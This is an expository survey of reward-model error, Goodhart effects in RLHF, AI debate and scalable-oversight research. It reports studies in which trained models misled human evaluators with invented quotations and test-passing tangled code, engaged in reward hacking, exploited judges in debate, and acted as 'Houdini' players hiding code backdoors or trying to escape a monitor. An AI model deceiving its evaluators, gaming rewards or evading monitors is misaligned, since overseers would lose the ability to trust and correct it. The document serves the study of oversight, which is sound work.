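Modest scores are more trustworthy when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed than when it is Gaussian, because most of the errors are smaller. A developer who tested only scores up to 2 would therefore prefer the heavy-tailed model. Above a score of about 3, though, its answers get worse as the score rises.

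For a large $t$, the density of the required error is roughly proportional to

$$(t - v)^{-4} \approx t^{-4}\left(1 + \frac{4v}{t}\right).$$

The factor in brackets is nearly 1 for any plausible $v$, so a huge score gives almost no information about the true value. Averaging $v$ with this weight gives $4/t$, which falls to zero, the level of the starting model, as $t$ grows.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, provided that the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The error's tail must be heavier than the true value's because, if $V$ and $X$ are independent and have the same distribution, each contributes $t/2$ on average by symmetry, even if both are heavy-tailed.

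If the error is not independent of the true value, selection can push the expected true value below its starting level. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which answers with large errors tend to be bad ones, so the expected true value falls to its minimum as the score rises. Oddly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also distinguishes between optimisation becoming useless and becoming harmful.

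### What a penalty on drift can guarantee

In RLHF, developers usually guard against errors in the learned reward by penalising the model for drifting from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the starting model's answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Now change the model so that one answer in 1,000 scores above 10,000, and leave the rest almost as they were. This adds about 10 or more to the average score, and the KL divergence is only about

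$$0.001 \times \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02.$$

Giving answers that score above a million once in 100,000 times adds as much to the average score, with a divergence of about 0.0003. With a lighter tail of $e^{-t}$, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of about 10 at either threshold. Under the heavy-tailed reward, a system can reach any average score while giving nearly everybody the same answers as before, so the penalty stays close to zero.

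The paper's results on the penalty have different conditions:

- If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some systems have an arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily little drift. If the true value is light-tailed, their average true value is close to the starting model's. None of this requires the error to be independent of the true value.
- If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit.

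The pessimistic result shows that bad solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think a bad outcome is likely if developers hold the drift to a fixed amount, because a system could then raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary answers get worse.

The optimistic result needs independence, which they say real reward models seem to violate. Suppose a reward model scores answers exactly if their true value is above 1 or below −1, but adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 4 to everything in between. The noise averages zero at every level of quality. But very high scores are then far more likely to come from a lucky mediocre answer than from an excellent one, so the expected true value can't keep rising. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. It should be 1, because the better answers in the noisy range need slightly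 less luck.)

They also examined two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian. Its scores for random token strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by 0.02.

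This is decent evidence that those reward models had no easy exploits of this kind. But it concerns the scores rather than their errors, and no search can cover all possible strings. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail of the scores for each prompt and adjusts how cautiously it picks an answer. The shape of the score distribution alone can't show whether the highest scores are accurate. *Whether or Where?* (2026) checks that directly, which requires answers with known outcomes.

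### How researchers measured over-optimisation

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, reports that as systems were optimised more heavily against a reward model, labellers at first liked their summaries more, then less and less. Eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

Human votes were too expensive for measuring the whole curve, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised against the small models and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method, the curves were

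$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - bd), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a - b\log d).$$

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The formula for the curve was chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, in that it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though this could depend on the experiment's settings.

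The labels in these experiments contained no noise, because the answer the gold model scored higher was always labelled as the better one. The whole decline therefore came from what the small models failed to learn. Independent Gaussian errors can't explain it either, because they make the true value rise in a straight line with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, but not at the lengths an optimised system reaches.

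*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) found a rise and fall with human annotators. Its simulated annotators reproduced the pattern only after the researchers made the simulated choices more variable, which suggests that noisy labels made the reward models easier to over-optimise.

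Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any difference between the labels and what people really want. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the set-up measures $R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}$ and sets $R^{\text{human}} - R^*$ to zero.

### The 2026 scaling study and its noisy labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

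$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the votes reveal nothing about the others. Selecting the best of $N$ Gaussian draws gains at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Drifting much further than the logarithm of the amount of data therefore brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

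They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model they recorded the highest gold score that selection reached. These peaks followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with $R^2$ between 0.970 and 0.992. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, so the returns from more data diminish steeply.

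They then drew the labels from a Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The same curve still fitted well, with $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.963. This is good evidence that the relationship holds under a great deal of Bradley-Terry noise. But $R^2$ measures only how well the curve fits, so it doesn't show how much the noise reduced the reward.

The experiment drew its simulated errors from the noise model that the training loss assumes, so it doesn't show that RLHF can tolerate annotators who are wrong a third of the time. The errors were independent, most common on close pairs, and never made the worse answer more likely to win than the better one. The proof for noisy labels ranks answers by Borda score, which gives the right order under these conditions if there are enough votes.

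A shared bias can do more damage with fewer wrong labels. Suppose annotators always prefer the answer with the higher $V + L$, where $V$ is true value and $L$ is the appeal of the answer's style. If $V$ and $L$ are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, annotators pick the worse answer in 25% of random pairs. With unlimited data, the reward model learns $V + L$ perfectly, so style takes the place of the error $X$ in the Gaussian example. Of 8,192 answers, the largest number in the study, the one this model scores highest would be about 2.7 standard deviations above average in true value. A reward model that had learned $V$ would pick one at 3.8. If $L$ were heavy-tailed, strong selection could lose nearly all of the gain in true value.

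Optimisation can also make systematic errors more frequent, because a system can learn to trigger them. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the checker that accepted near misses was passing nearly every wrong answer by about the 50th training step. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested whether optimisation can exploit human evaluators. They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge 250 outputs per task from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. For the story questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on general chatbot preferences and another trained on judgements of similar answers. For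 the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

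Correctness barely changed. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selective quotations and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Models trained on the true reward misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed rewards seem to have caused this behaviour.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The reward models in the story task never saw the stories. The language model saw only the opening of each, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. Neither had much chance of learning which answers were correct, so training mainly rewarded persuasion. In the Gaussian example, this amounts to removing $V$ from the score and selecting on $X$ alone.

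They reproduced the original pattern in the general-reward version, then supplied the full stories and switched to a newer language model. With both changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the added text, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the missing text and partly on the older set-up.

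The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. They are partly right, since nobody can read a story of about 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But the paper didn't mention the missing text and presented its set-up as standard RLHF. I think the corrected experiment is the better guide to what happens when a reward model can check the answers, and the original to what happens when it can't.

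Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short. This may have inflated the effect, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of it. They also accept the general concern and note that production systems optimised on feedback from users, rather than paid annotators, have already learned to mislead people.

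## Noise assumptions about the judge in AI debate

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments heard only one side. In AI debate, a second system argues against the first, and a judge who knows less than either decides which one wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training both systems to win such debates. Its central claim was that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one of its examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places.

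The whole debate can therefore turn on one small judgement, and researchers have made different assumptions about how that judgement goes wrong.

### A judge who never wavers

For their main theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm that gives each statement a fixed verdict, true or false. Later papers call this algorithm the human oracle. If both debaters play perfectly, a debate before this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

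For example, suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 primes below a million, and also says how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names a half where it is false. They repeat this with that half, and after about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime.

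This model has no noise. Suppose instead that the judge always misclassifies the same 0.1% of numbers. Alice can add one to the true total and place the extra prime at a number that the judge mistakes for a prime. Bob traces the lie to that number but loses. A judge who is 99.9% accurate over all numbers can therefore be wrong in every debate.

In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, debate made the judge much more accurate but made its remaining errors more systematic, which is a milder version of this problem. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them. Its errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. For example, it was easy to pass off a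 5 as an 8.

Irving and colleagues worried that people might behave similarly, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The first remedy they list is a majority vote of several judges, which helps only if most of the judges don't share the false belief.

### Random answers and repeated questions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows for people who answer inconsistently. Its human oracle answers yes to each question with some probability, and each answer is an independent draw, so asking the same question again gives more information about that probability.

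Suppose the oracle is right 60% of the time, and take the majority of $n$ answers. The majority can be wrong only if the share of right answers is at least 0.1 below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of independent quantities, limits the probability of this:

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2n(0.6 - 0.5)^2} = e^{-0.02n}.$$

The right-hand side falls to 0.01 at $n = \log(100)/0.02 \approx 230.3$, so 231 answers guarantee an error rate below 1%. The bound is loose, and about 130 answers would be enough. By the same bound, an oracle that is right 90% of the time needs 15 answers, and one that is right 51% of the time needs about 23,000.

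Debate reduces the number of human answers a developer needs. Without debate, checking all 1,000 steps of a plan with at most a 1% chance of any mistake would take 576 answers per step, or 576,000 in total. In a debate, people have to settle only the step that Bob disputes.

As with votes among annotators, repetition does nothing for a question that the oracle gets wrong every time.

Most judges probably combine random errors with a consistent lean. Signal-detection theory, a standard model in psychology, describes them with Gaussian noise like Thurstone's and a threshold. A correct answer makes an impression on the judge that averages $d/2$, a wrong answer makes one that averages $-d/2$, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The judge approves any answer whose impression exceeds the threshold $c$, so

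$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2} - c\right), \qquad P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d}{2} - c\right).$$

Here $d$ measures how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones, and $c$ measures how far the judge leans toward approving or rejecting answers. Judges who approve 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones have $d = 1.03$ and $c = -0.77$. If half of the answers are correct, one such judge is right 65% of the time, but a large panel deciding by majority vote approves every answer and is right only 50% of the time. A large panel judges both kinds of answer correctly only if the size of $c$, ignoring its sign, is less than $d/2$.

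The 2023 protocol needs more than the majority answer to each question, because the outcome of a plan may depend on exact probabilities. For each step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes. Bob can stop her at any figure he thinks is wrong. People then answer that one question many times, and Alice wins if their share of yes answers is close enough to her figure. In one example, a question in a plan for reviewing research on caffeine and learning is whether a certain study has a clear flaw. If Alice puts the probability of a yes at three-quarters, she wins if about three-quarters of the answers are yes.

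How close she has to be depends on a constant $K$. If every answer's probability changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final result must change by at most $K\delta$. A plan that needs 100 yes answers in a row has a $K$ of about 100, because lowering the probability of each yes from 100% to 99% lowers the chance of success from 100% to 37%. The number of human answers required grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the plan. Even with $K = 1$, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

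The theorem also treats whatever people would say as correct. If most raters misread a statistic in the same way, Alice has to match their misreading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works when the oracle is wrong on some questions.

### Claims that neither debater can check

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to an oracle with one fixed answer to each question and addresses a weakness of the debaters instead. Suppose a dishonest Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test to learn that a factor exists, but he has no efficient way to find it, so he doesn't know which range to dispute.

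In their protocol, Bob assigns each claim a probability instead of having to find the flaw. In this case, he gives a 10% chance that a given range contains the factor. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and she gains only if she gets the direction right. She can't find the factor either, so she gains very little.

Under this protocol, Bob can also defeat true arguments if they are fragile. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so $\rho = 4$. A proof with 50 steps that must all hold has $\rho = 50$, so a 2% chance of error in each step could be enough to defeat it.

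Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this requirement natural for fuzzy human judgements, since people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on a precise combination of imprecise claims. The definition also allows any correlation between errors in the subclaims, which improves on assuming independent noise. But it doesn't help if people are reliably wrong about the final question, because the theorem again defines the truth as the oracle's answer. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

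### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of all three papers, took up the case of reliably wrong answers in a 2025 post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. His proposal works as follows:

1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her.
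2. Bob commits to a rule that marks certain questions as ones that people get wrong.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.
4. The rule may mark at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions. To enforce this, the developer draws questions at random and counts how many the rule marks.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that would survive errors on any fraction $\epsilon$ of the questions.

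In the prime-counting debate, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1% lets Bob overrule the judge on 1,000 of the numbers below a million. He needs to overrule the judge only once to expose Alice's false extra prime. But a dishonest Bob could also strike out a real prime and defeat an honest count of 78,498. An honest Alice can therefore prove only approximate totals. For example, she can prove that there are more than 77,000 primes, because Bob can remove at most 1,000 of them.

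Bob's rule may be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether to mark a question, with its memory reset each time. The copy might have to work out a great deal about the debate in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid this.

### Which questions the errors are a fraction of

$\epsilon$ has no definite value until someone specifies the set of questions. Irving considers two sets: the questions people normally receive and the questions trained debaters put to the judge. Developers can find the second set by reading the debates. The two sets could be very different, because debaters might steer towards strange questions, nearly all from the small fraction that people get wrong. A judge who is right about 99% of ordinary questions could then be wrong in almost every debate.

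If the limit applies to ordinary questions, all the answers that matter to a debate on a narrow subject may make up less than $\epsilon$ of the total. Bob can then overrule every one of them, and an honest Alice loses. A comment under the post illustrates this with an oracle that reports whether any computer program will ever stop. If $\epsilon$ is a fraction of all programs, Bob can change every answer that bears on the program in dispute. If the limit applies to the debaters' own questions, Bob can't do this, but there is much less reason to believe that people answer 99% of those questions correctly.

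In the comments, the cryptographer Wei Dai objects that experiments can't establish $\epsilon$, because many of the questions debate is meant for have no known true answers to compare with people's answers. Irving replies that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers. Comparing ordinary judges with such teams would provide some evidence about $\epsilon$, if the developer knows which questions to sample. Otherwise, Irving would raise $\epsilon$ until debate stopped being useful for the task and then lower it a little.

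Neither answer fully meets the objection. An expert team can't reveal the mistakes it shares with ordinary judges. Irving's fallback gives the largest safety margin the task allows, but that margin may be smaller than people's true error rate, and he admits that the fallback "isn't amazing".

### People who know what the AI thinks

The theories leave open how real judges behave. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

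In most of those experiments, the judge didn't know which answer the AI favoured. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who did know, and who also knew that the AI was usually right. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a chatbot that answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the chatbot's own answer.

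People moved towards the chatbot's answer by 1.51 in log odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. This amounts to a constant shift of about 1.16 towards the chatbot's answer, with about 0.36 added when the answer was right and subtracted when it was wrong. The constant shift was about three times as large as the adjustment for correctness.

Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which is like a one-turn debate. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, but they moved less towards the chatbot's answer (1.07 against 1.60). They were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

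In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time, those without them 74%, and ten people who worked with no AI help 73%. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

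If people's errors were random, more evidence should have reduced their confidence in wrong answers. The result therefore suggests a systematic error, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. But nobody argued against GPT-4 in this study, so we can't tell whether an opponent would have corrected the error.

### Rhetoric and speaking order

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also gave judges an opponent's case. Each of 369 people read one of 68 AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In 64 of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim that anchors later judgements. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval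 2.9 to 14.2). The four techniques had estimated effects of 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

The typical effect of such rhetoric may be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges and put off none. The judge's error also favors whichever side uses the rhetoric, whether or not that side is telling the truth. If both debaters learned the same techniques, the effects might largely cancel, but the experiment never gave both sides the techniques.

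Speaking order seemed to matter more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker almost as often when that speaker was wrong (59%) as when that speaker was right (63%). On the signal-detection model, this gives a $d$ of only 0.10 and a lean of 0.28 towards the first speaker, so a large panel would nearly always choose the first speaker.

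However, the study used only four stories. The truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could explain the gap.

### Human and AI judges compared

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns. In the basic version, judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. These percentages imply that this version had 92 judges. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

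Debate improved the judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing, and more than half of the gain only brought them up to that level. Their final accuracy was about 1.5 standard errors above 50%.

Individual judges in this data were right about 61% of the time. Small groups of them voted for the right answer 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 67% of the time, but there were too few groups to tell whether the errors were independent. Confidence was a useful signal, since judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

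Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Some of these models already knew many of the answers, so Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold false beliefs about the topics. With these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%.

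Increasing the panels from three AI judges to seven brought no significant gain. This was likely because of the design, in which the researchers gave a majority of the judges in half of the panels a false belief. The discussions within the panels are more informative. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge who was right but outnumbered gave in 26% of the time, while one who was wrong and outnumbered switched to the right answer 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the first rate was lower, at 19%, and the second was higher, at 26%.

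### Debate as a source of reward labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate could supply better labels for training. The judges were all AI models, and the tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles whose solutions a computer can check. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model labelled the solution right or wrong.

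The table compares this with a judge who hears only the proposer. Gains are measured in macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges had checked the work themselves when they reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
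|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This pattern is plausible but not established, since there were only five pairs. The first gain also shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

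Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. On the signal-detection model, this means $d$ increased, because a judge who had only become more sceptical would also have rejected more right solutions. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

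Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on these labels. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trained models with debate. One found less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than with ordinary AI feedback. The other found that mathematical reasoning improved, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Whether AI judges make human errors

AI judges show some weaknesses that resemble human ones. The gpt-oss judge tended to summarise the critic, much as Recchia and colleagues' participants deferred to a chatbot. The rhetoric that swayed at least one of Liu and colleagues' AI judges also swayed people on average. But Liu and colleagues didn't show people the rewrites that had failed to sway an AI, so their result doesn't show that the same arguments fool both.

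AI judges also differ in the errors they make. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B tended to approve too many wrong solutions when they saw only the proposed answer, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject too many right ones. A correction for one judge's bias would make a judge with the opposite bias less accurate.

AI judges also differ from people in how random their answers are. Carro and colleagues ran the commercial AI judges at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Asking such a judge the same question 231 times provides hardly more information than asking once.

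## Noise assumptions in other ways of supervising stronger AI

Debate is one of several plans for weaker supervisors to oversee stronger AI. All of them depend on how often the supervisors will be wrong and in what way. Nobody can yet observe people supervising superhuman systems, so researchers make assumptions about these errors, some of them borrowed from the standard noise models.

### Forecasting oversight from Elo ratings

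Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. They had language models play both roles in four games:

- Mafia: five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them.
- Debate: a judge tries to pick the true side.
- Backdoor Code: an auditor looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.
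- Wargames: a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

Each model gets two Elo ratings per game, $E_G$ as a Guard and $E_H$ as a Houdini. The Guard wins with probability

$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a different unit, in which a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning. The fitted ratings are those that make the observed win rates most likely.

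To forecast games with future systems, the researchers had to relate these ratings to general ability. They measured general ability $g$ by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, and fitted a line with flat ends:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

The ends are flat because ability doesn't always affect results. A toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess. At the other extreme, two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses, however intelligent they are.

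The formula for the probability of winning is still logistic, but the flat ends change how the win rate depends on general ability. If the Houdini's rating kept rising in a straight line, the Guard's chance of winning would approach zero as the Houdini became more capable. If the Houdini's rating levels off 200 points above the Guard's, the Guard keeps winning 24% of the time. A lapse rate has a similar effect, but it is caused by inattention rather than the limits of the game.

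Engels and colleagues found the expected shape in a simple counting game, where ratings stopped rising once the models had discovered the winning strategy. For the oversight games, they chose between a straight line and versions with one or two flat ends, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but less in Backdoor Code. Houdini ratings in Backdoor Code combine two skills, writing a backdoor that works and hiding it. More capable models produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect than those of weaker models, so the result isn't clear evidence that capable models are better at deception.

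### Beyond the measured range

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Arena points stronger than the Guard. The estimate for Debate is the highest, at 51.7%, but this is barely better than chance because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates for Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames are 13.5%, 10.0% and 9.4%, though random play would almost never win those games.

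The models in the study had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the forecasts for a 400-point gap assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. If a Guard and an equally capable Houdini have equal ratings, and each Arena point adds one point to the Houdini's rating, the Guard's chance of winning against a Houdini 400 Arena points stronger is 9%. If the Houdini's rating instead levels off after 274 points, the chance is 17%. The fitting criterion can't show which is right, because the plateau would begin beyond the range of the data.

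The choice of curve matters less at this distance. A Gaussian curve that agrees with the logistic one at a 75% win rate would give 8% instead of 9%. At 800 points, the relative difference is larger, with the Gaussian curve giving 0.2% and the logistic 1%.

The forecasts also allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. One-step oversight of a system 400 points stronger then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and multiplying these rates gives a 58% chance that both succeed.

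That multiplication assumes the steps succeed or fail independently. Without this assumption, the chance that both succeed could be anywhere from 52% to 76%. Engels and colleagues list dependence between steps as a limitation, since their experiments tested only single steps.

### Small models as stand-ins for fallible people

Win rates don't show what a stronger model would learn from its supervisors' mistakes. In 2023, a team at OpenAI began studying this with small language models in place of people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

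$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 50%. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the PGR was typically about 50% on language tasks, but usually only about 10% on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

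The student did better than its labels, so it can't have copied all the errors in them. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of error made a difference. They trained simple classifiers on features that a language model had extracted from science questions, and compared three sets of labels:

1. The supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce every mistake. The student did little better than the supervisor.
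2. The researchers started from correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
3. They took an imitable supervisor's labels and added random flips. The student ended up close to that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

This fits the research on image classifiers and automatic checkers, which suggests that wrong labels do limited harm as long as the right label is the most common one on every kind of question the student can recognise.

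Burns and colleagues also flipped the labels of the longest prompts in their main language tasks, and the student learned those errors much faster than a weak model's errors. In an extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, which made copying trivially easy, and the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions had given a PGR of about 80% on the original tasks, but it gave only 5% in this test.

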